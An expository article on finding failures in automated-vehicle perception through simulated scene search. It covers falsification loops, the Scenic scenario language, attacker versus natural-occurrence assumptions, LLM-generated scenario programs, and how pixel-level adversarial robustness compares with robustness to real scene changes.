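# Simulation-based falsification of vehicle perception: searching scene parameters for failures

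## What it means to search for scenes that make a vehicle fail

Falsification is a search for an input that makes a system violate a stated requirement. Vehicle perception is the part of an automated car's software that turns camera images and other sensor data into a description of the road. To test it in a simulator, a program varies physical features of the scene, such as the height of the sun, the colour of a parked car or the position of a traffic cone. The program renders each scene, feeds the images to the software and checks the outcome against the requirement. A scene that makes the software violate the requirement is a counterexample, which developers can replay, study and use for training.

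Engineers turned to simulation because road driving turns up rare failures slowly, and some of those failures hurt people. In *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) reviewed 86 papers on the subject. They describe the number of situations an automated vehicle may meet as virtually infinite and consider miles driven far from sufficient for judging risk. Carmakers limit the situations they must consider by fixing an operational design domain, the roads, weather and speeds in which a system has to work. Even within that domain, nobody can drive every combination, so someone has to choose which ones to test.

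### The driving stack and its learned part

Engineers usually divide an automated vehicle's software, called the driving stack, into stages. Perception takes the raw output of cameras, radar and lidar (ranging by laser) and produces a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where those objects will be a few seconds later. Planning picks a path and a speed, and control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. Some newer designs combine several stages in one trained network. A tester may examine the perception model alone or the full stack, and the software being tested is called the system under test.

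Perception errors pass to later stages of the driving software, but many disappear before they affect how the car drives. Zhang and colleagues describe a sudden glare that makes a camera-based detector miss the vehicle ahead in a single frame. The tracking software carries objects over from one frame to the next, so it will very likely compensate. If the detector keeps missing the vehicle, the car may not brake in time, which can lead to a crash on a motorway when the following distance is short.

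Engineers can write down much of what correct behaviour means for planning and control, but this is harder for perception. Developers train a neural network on labelled images because nobody can state, in terms of pixels, what makes an image contain a pedestrian. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) ask what the specification of a module that tells humans from other objects could be, and suspect that writing one may be impossible. Listing the right answer for every possible image is also infeasible. A colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million values, each an integer from 0 to 255, so there are 256 to the power of 1.8 million possible images, a number with more than four million digits.

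One way to avoid specifying the learned component is to specify the behaviour of the whole system instead. "Keep a minimum distance from every object while moving" is easy to state precisely and doesn't mention neural networks. A perception error then matters to the extent that it leads the vehicle to break the rule. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, illustrate this with two images that the same network misclassified. In the first, the other car is too far away to be a hazard. In the second, the other car is slightly on the wrong side of the road and close enough to cause a violation.

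### The loop

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, define the task as finding x such that f(x) ∉ ψ, where x is whatever the tester may change in the environment, f is the simulation that turns x into a recorded run, and ψ is the set of runs that satisfy the requirement. In the scene-based version, x is a list of scene parameters, which are numbers or choices that describe the scene in physical terms.

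A person first decides which scene parameters may vary and how far. The permitted combinations form the scene space, which testers often define with a short program in a language such as Scenic. An algorithm called the sampler then picks one point in that space. The simulator builds the scene, renders what the sensors would record and runs the system under test on the result. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle's actions change the next image. For example, if the car brakes, the obstacle grows more slowly in the frame.

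When the run ends, a monitor (a piece of code that evaluates the recorded run) gives it a robustness score. For example, if the car must always stay at least 2 metres from an obstacle, a run with a smallest distance of 3.5 metres scores +1.5. A run with a smallest distance of 1.2 metres scores −0.8 and is a counterexample. The score goes back to the sampler, which can use it to choose a next scene closer to violating the requirement. The loop continues until it finds a violation or the computing budget runs out.

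In an experiment with VerifAI, a toolkit that Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) presented in *VERIFAI*, a simulated car had to steer around a disabled vehicle behind traffic cones. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car began its lane change when that estimate fell below 15 metres. The search could vary the positions and orientations of all objects, the colour of the disabled vehicle, and the cruising speed and reaction time of the test car. It found that the network failed to detect the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed. An engineer can easily understand that counterexample, which is a large part of the appeal of searching over scenes.

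### A constructed example

The example below is constructed. It describes no real vehicle, and its numbers are there to keep later calculations simple.

A car with camera-based emergency braking approaches a stopped car at 50 km/h. It must stop without touching it. At that speed it covers 13.9 metres every second, so each half second in which the detector misses the stopped car costs about 7 metres. The tester varies four scene parameters, all uniform over their ranges and independent of one another. Unknown to the tester, the braking system fails exactly when three conditions hold at once:

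| Scene parameter | Range | Failure requires | Share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun elevation | 0 to 30 degrees | below 1.5 degrees | 0.05 |
| Paint brightness of the stopped car | 0 to 1 | above 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Road wetness | 0 to 1 | above 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Lateral offset of the stopped car | −1 to +1 m | any value | 1 |

The failing region therefore takes up 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.001, or 0.1%, of the scene space. The cause might be that a sun on the horizon, reflected in a wet road, washes out a pale car. Lateral offset does not affect the failure, but the tester does not know that and has to search along it too.

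Changing one parameter at a time from the middle of every range will not find this failure. The tester starts with the sun at 15 degrees and brightness and wetness at 0.5, then moves each parameter through its whole range while holding the others fixed. Every run passes because each meets at most one of the three conditions.

The 0.1% is a share of the scene space the tester defined. It does not by itself measure how often the failure would occur on real roads, where low sun, pale cars and wet asphalt are not uniformly distributed.

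### Proof, chance and replay

Seshia and colleagues describe formal verification, in the sense of proof, as starting from a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to check. The answer is yes or no, and a no typically comes with a counterexample. A yes means the property holds for every input the environment model allows. In the constructed example, a verifier would have to account for all combinations of the four parameters and their effects through the renderer, the network, the brakes and the tyres, and the correct answer would be no.

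Corso and colleagues note that small neural networks can be verified, but networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large. Testers then treat the system as a black box, feeding it inputs and recording outputs without reasoning about its internals. Falsification still works under that restriction because a single concrete run is enough to refute a safety requirement. No finite number of passing runs can prove the requirement when the scene parameters are continuous, so a search that finds no failure is much weaker evidence of safety than a successful verification. Corso and colleagues write that confidence grows with further sampling, but how much confidence, and in what, depends on how the search covered the parameter space.

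The literature is inconsistent about whether falsification counts as a formal method. Seshia and colleagues count a simulation-based search for violations as formal verification if it starts from a formal requirement, and mention that it is also called "semi-formal". The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, groups falsification with sampling-based methods and treats formal methods separately, a more useful division here.

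Random testing draws scenes from the space and ignores the scores. In the example, each draw has one chance in a thousand of failing, so the first failure takes a thousand runs on average, and a batch of a thousand runs has a 37% chance (0.999 to the power of 1000) of showing none. Guided search tries to find failures in fewer runs by following near misses. In experiments on complex system models, Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues (2011, *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*) found that guidance by robustness falsified requirements more consistently than uniform sampling did. Guidance helps only if the scores get worse toward the failing region. If the car in the example stopped with the same safe margin everywhere outside the failing 0.1%, the scores would not help locate the failures.

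Unlike guided search, random testing also gives an unbiased estimate of the share of scenes that fail. If 3 of 3,000 random scenes fail, the estimate is 0.1%. A guided search deliberately concentrates its runs on scenes likely to fail, so the raw proportion of failures in its log means little without a correction. Corso and colleagues therefore treat finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as three separate tasks. The two approaches overlap in practice, since VerifAI itself offers uniform random sampling as one of its samplers.

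Replaying recorded drives is the other common alternative. Engineers feed old sensor logs to a new version of the software and compare its output with what happened on the drive. Real images are a considerable advantage, but a log holds only situations that some vehicle has already met. It covers the example only if a recorded vehicle approached a pale stopped car on a wet road with the sun within 1.5 degrees of the horizon. In a plain replay, the images also don't change with the new software's actions. If the software brakes a second earlier than the recorded car did, the next frame still shows the view from the recorded car's position, and from then on the test no longer matches what the software did.

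### From control models to cameras

Falsification predates learned perception and developed around hybrid systems, which combine continuous physics with discrete switching, as an automatic gearbox does. Engineers stated requirements in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold over time, such as speed staying below 120 throughout the first 20 seconds. *Monte-Carlo techniques for falsification of temporal properties of non-linear hybrid systems* (Nghiem, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2010) described a random walk over a system's inputs that used the robustness of such a formula to steer towards violations. *S-TaLiRo* (Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues) presented a toolbox that applies this kind of search to models in Simulink, a widely used simulation environment. *Falsification of LTL Safety Properties in Hybrid Systems* (Plaku, Kavraki and Vardi, 2012) instead combined model checking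 with motion planning.

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) extended falsification to systems with neural networks in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*. They believed theirs was the first approach to falsify temporal-logic requirements of closed-loop systems with learned parts. They tested it on emergency braking behind a stationary car, with initial speeds up to 40 mph and distances up to 60 metres. Radar measured the distance within 30 metres; beyond that, the system relied on a camera and an image classifier.

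Searching all possible images was infeasible, so one study split the problem. It first simulated the braking system with a classifier that was always right, then with one that was always wrong. The starting conditions that were safe in the first case but unsafe in the second made up the "region of uncertainty", where the classifier's answer decided the outcome. Separately, the study varied the sideways position, distance and brightness of a car in pictures of a desert highway, and ran the classifier on 1,000 samples. AlexNet, an image classifier trained on general photographs, tended to miss cars in the middle of the road.

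Combining the halves produced full counterexamples. At 27 mph and 45 metres, with the car in the middle of the road in a dark picture, the run scored −23.86, meaning a collision. Moving the car to one side and changing nothing else raised the score to +9.09. Other candidates in the uncertain region were harmless. The pictures were altered and the classifier had not been trained for driving, so the result is weak evidence about production vehicles of the time. It did show that searching a few scene parameters could connect a classifier's mistake to a crash.

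An extended version of the paper added a simulated car that had to brake for cows. The detector had reached 95% accuracy on its validation images, yet most of the simulations that used the images it misclassified ended in a collision.

*Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* generalized the approach the following year, arguing that testers should prioritize changes that can arise naturally where the network operates and judge them by their effect on the whole system. In 2019, VerifAI made the loop available as a general-purpose tool, using Scenic to describe the scenes and storing counterexamples in a table for later analysis.

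The older line of work continues in a yearly competition. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares eight falsification tools on benchmarks that include an automatic transmission, a pacemaker and the ground-collision avoidance of an F-16. Some of the controllers are neural networks, but none of the models has a camera, so the competition gives little guidance on how the same search algorithms perform when each run must also render images for a perception network.

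## Describing the scenes with a probabilistic program

A search can find failures only in the scenes it can generate, so the tester has to specify which scenes those are. Drawing every parameter at random from a range works poorly once several objects share a road. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of 12 cars placed uniformly at random, where some would face sideways or backwards and some would overlap. The paper's language, also called Scenic, is a probabilistic programming language, in which a program can draw random values and impose conditions on the result. Fremont, Dreossi and colleagues (2018) had introduced it with a program of about 20 lines that generates scenes of bumper-to-bumper traffic. The 2020 version added movement over time.

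### Objects, positions and random values

Every physical thing in a Scenic program is an object with properties such as position, heading, width and colour. Each object belongs to a class, which supplies a default for any property the programmer leaves out. In the library for the video game Grand Theft Auto V, used in the first experiments, a car's default position is a uniformly random point on the road and its default heading is the direction of traffic there. Two short lines, one for the car that carries the camera and one for another car, are therefore enough to produce a plausible scene. The camera car is always named `ego`.

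Users override the defaults with short phrases such as `left of spot by 0.5`, which Scenic calls specifiers. To put a car half a metre from the kerb, Scenic needs the car's width to locate its edge, and the width depends on the model. Scenic therefore sets the properties in an order that respects these dependencies, regardless of the order in which they were written. It reports an error if two specifiers fix the same property or depend on each other in a circle.

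Random values come from a few built-in distributions, including normal distributions, weighted choices, and uniform ranges such as `Range(20, 40)`. A variable keeps the value it has drawn, so after `x = Range(0, 1)` the pair `(x, x)` always lies on the diagonal of the unit square. Two properties can therefore be made to vary together by defining both with the same variable.

### The running example as a program

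The emergency-braking example fits in nine lines of slightly simplified Scenic:

```
1  model scenic.simulators.carla.model
2  param sun_elevation = Range(0, 30)
3  param wetness = Range(0, 1)
4  paint = Range(0, 1)
5  ego = new Car on road, with speed 13.9
6  stopped = new Car offset by (Range(-1, 1), 45),
7      with color Color(paint, paint, paint)
8  require stopped.position in ego.lane
9  terminate when ego.speed < 0.1
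```

Line 1 loads the library for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Lines 2 and 3 define global parameters, which Scenic does not interpret. It passes their sampled values to the code that connects it to the simulator, and that code has to use them to set the sunlight and the water on the road. If the code ignores `wetness`, the program still runs without an error, but every road stays dry.

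Line 4 draws the paint brightness, which line 7 uses for red, green and blue alike, so the stopped car is always a shade of grey. Line 5 puts the test car on a random piece of road at 13.9 metres per second, or 50 km/h. The test car has no scripted behaviour because the system under test drives it. Line 6 places the stopped car 45 metres ahead and up to a metre to either side. The cars are 4.5 metres long, so the gap between them is 40.5 metres. Braking at 8 metres per second squared takes about 12 metres, which leaves the detector roughly two seconds to react.

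Line 8 requires the centre of the stopped car to be in the test car's lane. This also excludes most bends, since a point 45 metres straight ahead on a bend usually lies outside the lane. If the line required the whole car to be in the lane, a 1.8-metre-wide car in a 3.5-metre lane could sit at most 0.85 metres off centre, and the program would silently discard the outer 15% of the offset range. Line 9 ends the run when the test car has stopped, and a time limit ends runs in which it never stops.

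### From program to scene

A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes. In principle, the software runs the program with random draws, discards every run that violates a `require` statement, and rescales the probabilities of the rest. In a simple example from Fremont and colleagues, drawing `x` from `Range(0, 1)` and requiring `x > 0.5` makes `x` uniform between 0.5 and 1. In their version, objects must by default stay inside the workspace, not overlap, and be visible from the camera car.

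A soft requirement, written `require[0.5]`, is enforced with the stated probability and otherwise has no effect. Fremont and colleagues say this makes the condition hold with at least that probability. Suppose the example gains a soft requirement, with probability 0.5, that wetness exceed 0.8, which happens by chance in 20% of draws. If the software decides once per scene whether to enforce the requirement and keeps that decision through all its retries, 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60% of scenes have a wet road, and the failing share triples to 0.3%. If it decided again on every retry, it would accept more dry scenes, and only 0.2 / 0.6, or 33%, of scenes would have a wet road, which is less than the guaranteed 50%.

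Drawing scenes until one meets all the requirements is rejection sampling. It reproduces the intended distribution exactly, but it can be slow, and it never finishes if no scene can meet the requirements. It is easy to write impossible requirements by accident. In the 2020 language, the default view distance is 50 metres, so a stopped car 60 metres ahead would always fail the visibility check under that default.

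Pruning reduces the number of rejected scenes by removing impossible positions before sampling. If a car must lie entirely on the road and its edge is at least 0.9 metres from its centre, the sampler can ignore a 0.9-metre strip along each side. Scenic also prunes by heading, by the width a group of objects needs, and by reachability. For example, a car that must reach a junction within 5 seconds at no more than 20 metres per second has to start within 100 metres of it. In Fremont and colleagues' experiments, every reasonable program needed at most several hundred attempts, which took a few seconds, and pruning could cut the number of attempts by a factor of three or more.

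### Behaviours over time

Moving objects follow behaviours, which are functions that choose an action, such as a throttle setting, at each time step. A behaviour can depend on the current state of the simulation and interrupt another behaviour. For instance, a car may follow its lane until an object comes within 5 metres and then brake. In the running example, the stopped car could wait until the test car is 15 metres away and then pull out.

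A Scenic program with behaviours produces a starting scene and a policy, which maps the history of the run to the next actions of the scripted road users. Scenic leaves the physics to the simulator, which works out what those actions do and sends the new state back.

Requirements can also apply over time, as in `require always` and `require eventually`, and the test discards runs that violate them. Users have to keep these conditions separate from the safety requirement. Requiring the two cars always to stay apart, for example, would discard every collision, and the search would report no failures. A subtler problem arises when a condition depends on the test car's actions. If the program keeps only runs in which the test car eventually enters a junction, it discards those in which the software stops short, so two versions of the software are no longer tested on the same distribution of scenes.

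### Three dimensions

Early Scenic modeled the world as flat and objects as boxes. Its visibility checks ignored obstructions, so in a camera test the program could label a car as visible when a building hid it. Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues (2023), in *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0*, replaced the boxes with 3D meshes and the visibility check with ray tracing, which follows lines of sight and accounts for obstructions. Objects now have yaw, pitch and roll, and the software can place a car on a sloping road without sinking it into the surface.

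Scenic 3 also accepts any condition in linear temporal logic. In one case study, set at a junction lined with buildings, one line of code required the crossing car to stay hidden until it was within 75 metres. The older version would have mislabelled some images of this scene, and users had to remove such errors by hand.

In the other case study, a falsification test without a camera, Vin and colleagues generated furnished rooms for a robot vacuum that had to clean a third of the floor within five minutes. They ran 25 simulations for each number of toys on the floor, and the robot's average robustness score fell as they added toys. With 16 toys, 44% of runs failed to meet this requirement.

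### The program as an assumption

A Scenic program defines a set of possible scenes and a probability distribution over them. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) treats such a program as a precise model of a system's environment. Every test result, whether a failure rate or a particular scene in which the system fails, is therefore conditional on the world matching the program.

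A probabilistic program defines a set of scenes and a distribution over them. To estimate how often a failure will happen without an attacker, a tester needs a distribution that resembles how often scenes occur where the vehicle is used, known as the operational distribution. The distribution matters little for attacks, because an attacker can pick the worst scene however rare it is. A threat assumption must specify the set of scenes, the parameters the attacker controls, and the limits on each parameter.

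One possible environmental assumption for the running example is that sun elevation, paint brightness, road wetness and lateral offset are independent and uniform over the ranges in the program when the car approaches a stopped car at 50 km/h on a straight road. Under that assumption, the system fails in 0.1% of approaches.

An attacker assumption could be that someone owns the stopped car, can paint it any uniform grey, and can park it up to a metre from the centre of the lane. The attacker cannot touch the test car, its software, the road surface or the lighting. The attacker controls the parameters *a*, within a permitted set *A*, and nature draws the others, *w*. The quantity of interest is the highest failure probability the attacker can reach:

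max over *a* in *A* of P(failure | *a*, *w* random).

With any paint brighter than 0.9, the failure needs only a low sun and a wet road, so its probability is 0.05 × 0.2 = 1%, ten times the natural rate. Letting the attacker choose the time changes the result much more:

| What the attacker chooses | What chance decides | Failure probability per approach |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | 0.1% |
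| Paint | Sun, wetness | 1% |
| Paint and time of day | Wetness | 20% |
| Paint, time of day and a wet day | Only the offset, which has no effect | 100% |

The formula assumes that the attacker chooses before random conditions such as the weather are drawn. An attacker who sees the weather first may do better. If the perception system failed on pale cars in low sun and on black cars at dusk, an attacker who painted one car once could exploit only one weakness, while an attacker with two cars could exploit both.

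Scenic lets a user leave some parameters to an outside search tool such as VerifAI, and Fremont and colleagues note that these parameters need no fixed distribution. This suits parameters that an attacker controls, while weather and traffic can remain random draws. Soft requirements with a probability below one change how often scenes occur without excluding any, so they affect the first row of the table but not the last.

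### What the program leaves out

The nine-line program fixes the distance and speed as constants. It has no parameter for road slope, dirt on the lens, the shape of the stopped car or the headlights of oncoming traffic. The simulator or the library sets these, along with cloud cover, which determines whether a low sun causes glare. Because the program does not vary road slope, a search over it cannot find a failure that requires a hill.

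The program also assumes that the parameters are independent. Dew can wet a road at sunrise, so wet roads may be more common when the sun is low. If 40% of roads were wet at such times instead of 20%, the failing share would be 0.2%, double the program's figure. Scenic can express such a link by making the range of one variable depend on another, but whoever writes the program has to know about the link.

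Authors often choose ranges because they are easy to write. The program only includes sun elevations up to 30 degrees. On an equinox day at 50 degrees north, the sun is higher than that for about five of the twelve hours of daylight, and the program covers none of those hours. If traffic were even through the day and the system never failed under a high sun, about 0.06% of daylight approaches would fail. Even careful models mix measured and convenient choices. The Grand Theft Auto library used by Fremont and colleagues takes car colours from real statistics but draws uniformly from 13 car models.

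Testers can check some of the program's probabilities against recorded drives. The program predicts a sun below 1.5 degrees together with wetness above 0.8 in 1% of approaches, or 100 out of 10,000. If a log of 10,000 approaches from the same conditions contained 200 of them, the difference would be far outside chance variation, and the program would need correcting. Adding pale paint reduces the expected number to 10, and for rarer combinations it soon falls below one, so data is scarcest for the combinations that a search tends to find. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (2021) also uses a program as a query to find matching scenes in labelled real data.

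### Standards for scenarios and operating conditions

ASAM, a standards association for the car industry, released the scenario language OpenSCENARIO 2.0 in 2022 and now calls it OpenSCENARIO DSL. Its users declare road users, actions and constraints, and a tool looks for concrete scenarios that satisfy them. Like a Scenic program, these declarations define a set of permitted scenarios. A Scenic program also defines a probability distribution over that set, whereas constraints alone leave the choice of scenario to the tool. Constraints are enough if the analysis assumes that an attacker chooses the scenario, but a claim about how often failures occur naturally needs a distribution from another source.

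ISO 34503, published in 2023, is a standard vocabulary for operational design domains, arranged under scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as rain and light) and dynamic elements (traffic and the vehicle's own speed). A description using this vocabulary might permit urban roads in moderate rain at up to 50 km/h, without placing any object in a scene. It works well as a checklist for a scenario program, because each condition in it should appear in the program as a parameter or a deliberate constant. Light rain would be missing from the running example, which wets the road but has no rain falling in front of the camera.

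### Programs written by language models

Writing Scenic takes practice, so researchers have tried having large language models write the programs from plain descriptions. In 2024, Elmaaroufi, Shanker and colleagues presented ScenicNL, which turned California's public reports of collisions involving automated vehicles into Scenic programs by chaining several prompts and feeding compiler errors back to the model. According to *David vs. Goliath* (Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025), ScenicNL's developers reported that 90% of the programs were syntactically correct, while a later comparison by Xu on 100 other crash cases put the figure at about 80%.

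Syntactic correctness is a weak test because, as Bauerfeind and colleagues point out, a file containing only comments would pass. They gave 13 models 30 descriptions and tried 14 prompting methods. GPT-4o, the best model overall, produced programs that compiled in 87% of cases and yielded a simulation in 70%. Eleven researchers then rated the simulations against the descriptions, and GPT-4o scored 52.8 out of 100, compared with 93.8 for the human-checked reference programs. The smallest model they rated, with 1.5 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o on compiling (90%) and producing a simulation (83%), but its scenes often omitted key elements or added unrequested ones.

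Longer descriptions are harder to turn into programs. *Chat2Scenic* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) collects 123 scenarios from United Nations vehicle regulations, US crash data and a CARLA benchmark. Its system writes a program piece by piece, showing the model the earlier pieces and similar examples each time. With Gemini 3 Flash, 76% of the programs ran in the simulator. Human evaluators compared each program that ran with its description and found an average match of 76% as well, for an overall accuracy of 58%. Weather and time of day matched in 96% of cases where they applied, but moving and static objects in only 58%. On the same benchmark and with the same model, the method from *David vs. Goliath* produced running programs in just 16% of cases. A success rate on one set of descriptions is evidently a poor guide to the rate on another. Newer models may do better on all of these tests.

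Scores are higher when the model is given a simpler job. In *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026) had GPT-4o mini fill in a fixed form from US crash reports and sketches, and a template then converted the form into Scenic. On 50 cases, the form matched a human-written version in every environment and road field. Of the other two categories, road users and the traffic rules they broke, one matched at 97% and the other at 98%, but the abstract and the results section disagree about which is which.

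The weakness of this approach is the template, which turns every daytime crash into 12:00 and every night-time crash into 22:00. An unreported speed becomes 10 metres per second, with a typical range of 8 to 12. Gao and colleagues likewise default to a clear noon when the description is unclear about the weather. A report of a driver dazzled at sunset would therefore produce a Scenic program with the sun high in the sky, and no search over that program could find the failure in the running example. The problem would not show up in the accuracy figures, which all compare the generated scene with the text. None of the three papers measures whether the ranges and probabilities in the generated programs match real roads.

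## Scene changes compared with small pixel perturbations

Most research on the robustness of image networks has studied pixel-norm perturbations, which add small numbers to the pixels of a finished image instead of changing the scene as a scenario program does. The size of the change is limited per pixel or in total, without reference to the scene. If a network that withstands such changes also withstood low sun and wet roads, much of the search over scenes would be unnecessary.

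### What a pixel bound promises

Write an image as a list x of n numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel and colour channel. A perturbation δ is a list of the same length, and the network receives x + δ. Two bounds on δ are common:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ| ≤ ε, or ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²) ≤ ε.

Small pixel perturbations can be limited in two ways. One limits the change to each pixel value separately, usually to ε = 8/255, or eight of the 256 brightness levels, which people rarely notice. The other limits the total change across the image. In both cases the permitted images form a ball around the original image x, and a network is robust at x if its answer is correct for every image in the ball.

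Attackers search the ball with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack works out which way to move each pixel value to raise the network's error, moves them all a little, cuts back anything beyond ε and repeats. Adversarial training runs this attack during training and teaches the network on the results:

min over θ of the average of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y),

where θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct answer and L for the error. The promise is empirical. The network resists the attacks that its developers tried, and a stronger attack may still succeed.

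Certification proves that perturbations below a given size cannot change the output. In randomized smoothing (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), the network classifies many copies of the image, each with random normal noise of standard deviation σ, and the most common answer becomes the output. If the question is whether there is a car ahead, and the network answers "yes" on a noisy copy with probability at least p, then no perturbation δ with ‖δ‖₂ below σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the output, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, that radius is 0.58.

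Both guarantees concern an attacker who can alter the image between the lens and the network. Someone who parks a pale car in the lane can't do this, and a low sun involves no attacker.

### How far a small step in the scene moves the pixels

In an image from a camera with 1280 by 720 pixels and a 90-degree field of view, one metre at a distance of 40 metres spans 16 pixels. The stopped car of the running example is 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high, so at that distance it appears about 29 pixels wide and 24 high. Suppose its pale paint has a brightness of 242 out of 255 and the wet asphalt around it has a brightness of 60.

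Moving the car one metre to the side uncovers a strip of road 16 pixels wide and covers an equal strip on the other side. In total, 768 pixels change by 182 levels, about 23 times the usual perturbation bound of 8. A 10-centimetre move, a twentieth of the offset range, shifts each edge of the car by 1.6 pixels, and some pixels along each edge still change by at least 146 levels.

Lowering the sun from 15 to 12 degrees, a change of a tenth of its range, cuts the direct light on the road by about a fifth. With a fixed exposure and a typical camera response, asphalt with a pixel value of 120 drops to about 109, and this drop exceeds the bound across the whole road. Automatic exposure would cancel much of the drop, but not the change in shadows. A car 1.5 metres high casts a shadow 5.6 metres long at 15 degrees and 7.1 metres long at 12, so a strip of road about 1.5 metres wide goes from lit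 to dark.

Scene changes differ from small pixel perturbations in how the change is spread across the image as much as in its size. Moving the car one metre gives ‖δ‖₂ = 34, about 59 times the certified radius of 0.58. But the ℓ∞ ball with ε = 8/255 contains perturbations with a larger ℓ₂ norm than the move, since changing every value by the full 8 levels gives ‖δ‖₂ = 52. The ball allows every value to change, but only slightly, while moving the car changes 0.08% of the pixels by a large amount.

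The two sets overlap only in a small patch around the original image. The program varies four parameters, so for a fixed road its images form at most a four-dimensional surface in a space of 2.76 million dimensions. Almost every image in the ball lies off that surface, so no combination of sun, paint, wetness and offset produces it. A change in paint brightness of up to about 0.03 stays inside the ball, as does a sideways move of up to 2.7 millimetres. Covering the two-metre offset range for one pale car would therefore take about 360 certified images, and covering the other parameters would multiply that number.

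Neither kind of robustness implies the other. A network can be correct on every image in the ball around each test image and still fail on an image 182 levels away. A network can also handle every scene in the program but fail on a noise pattern that no scene produces. One kind of robustness could still predict the other in practice, since training against noise might teach a network features that also work when the sun is low.

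### Whether one predicts the other

The first large comparisons used corruption benchmarks. Hendrycks and Dietterich published the standard one in 2019, with 15 effects such as noise, blur, fog, snow and JPEG compression, each at five severities. A formula applies each effect to the finished image. These changes are much larger than a pixel-norm bound allows, but they aren't scene changes, because the formula doesn't use the layout of the scene, such as where the road is. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) says that measuring robustness to every possible corruption is an ill-posed problem with no formal description, which is why researchers settled on fixed lists.

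In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori and colleagues (2020) found that robustness to such synthetic changes is at most weakly predictive of robustness to shifts that arise naturally between sets of photographs. Techniques that helped on altered pictures often did nothing for natural shifts, and only training on more diverse data helped on several of those shifts. They also argued that comparisons of robustness must control for accuracy, because a better classifier may do better on shifted images without being more robust.

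Newer, larger comparisons give mixed results. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) covers 61 object detectors and 76 segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel. It records each model's worst score under pixel-norm attacks and its worst score under corruptions. The two scores were uncorrelated across the detectors, but nearly all detectors scored very low on the worst corruption, so a real relationship would have been hard to see. Accuracy on ordinary images strongly predicted robustness to corruption.

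For segmentation, attacks at 8/255 broke almost every model, which left no useful comparison between them. Under attacks with a bound on ‖δ‖₂, models that resisted better also tended to handle corruptions better. The paper describes this link as "positive, but not strong" in one passage and as strong in its summary. Both scores also rose with ordinary accuracy, so the link may only reflect that some models are better overall. Segmentation models that did well on synthetic corruptions also did well in real adverse conditions, which is a more encouraging result than that of Taori and colleagues.

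A direct test requires training the same network with and without pixel attacks and then changing the conditions. *From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) did this for traffic signs, with adversarial training at 8/255. In the heaviest rain, the adversarially trained network recognised 54.0% of signs and the ordinary one 57.9%. In light snow, the adversarially trained network reached 96.6%, within a percentage point of the best specialised method, so it held up under mild changes.

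The same experiment included a generator that redraws a picture under a weather setting z. Training with random draws of z raised accuracy in the heaviest rain to 66.1%, and training with a PGD search for the worst z raised it to 70.2%. Both methods used mild weather in training. About two thirds of the gain over ordinary training came from knowing the kind of change in advance, and the rest came from the search. Pixel-based training lacked this knowledge, which put it at a disadvantage, but a developer who knows to expect rain would have it too. The network had only two convolutional layers, and the images were 32 pixels square, far smaller than those from a driving camera.

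Some tests of driving detectors measure the effect of real conditions but not of pixel attacks. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), Mahin, Das and colleagues trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes and tested them on real fog, rain, snow and night scenes. Accuracy fell by up to 62.9%, with the largest drop at night. The clear and adverse images come from different datasets, so some of the drop probably reflects different cameras and places. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), YOLO versions 9 to 11 and the transformer-based RT-DETR all lost accuracy steadily as synthetic corruptions of everyday photographs grew more severe. *Safety2Drive* (2025) reports that snow seriously affected a camera detector in every type of simulated driving scenario it tried, while a lidar detector was less affected by the corruptions.

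### Shadows, cracks and reflections

Lane detection offers a closer test, because a shadow or a repaired crack can look like a painted line while the rest of the picture stays clear. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces LanEvil++, a benchmark built from 94 editable scenes in the CARLA simulator. It has 14 effects, each at five severities, in four groups: road damage, traffic that hides the markings, shadows and reflections. Seven lane detectors were trained on 40,000 undisturbed images and tested on 50,292 images with and without the effects.

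On average, the effects lowered the detectors' accuracy, the share of lane points placed within 20 pixels of the truth, by 5.27 points. The F1 score, which counts whole lanes and penalises both missed and invented ones, fell by 10.49 points. Shadows lowered accuracy most, by 7.20 points, but reflections lowered the F1 score slightly more than shadows did (13.4 points against 12.8, averaged over the seven detectors). Severity mattered more than the type of effect, with accuracy falling by 2.51 points at the mildest level and 19.07 at the harshest.

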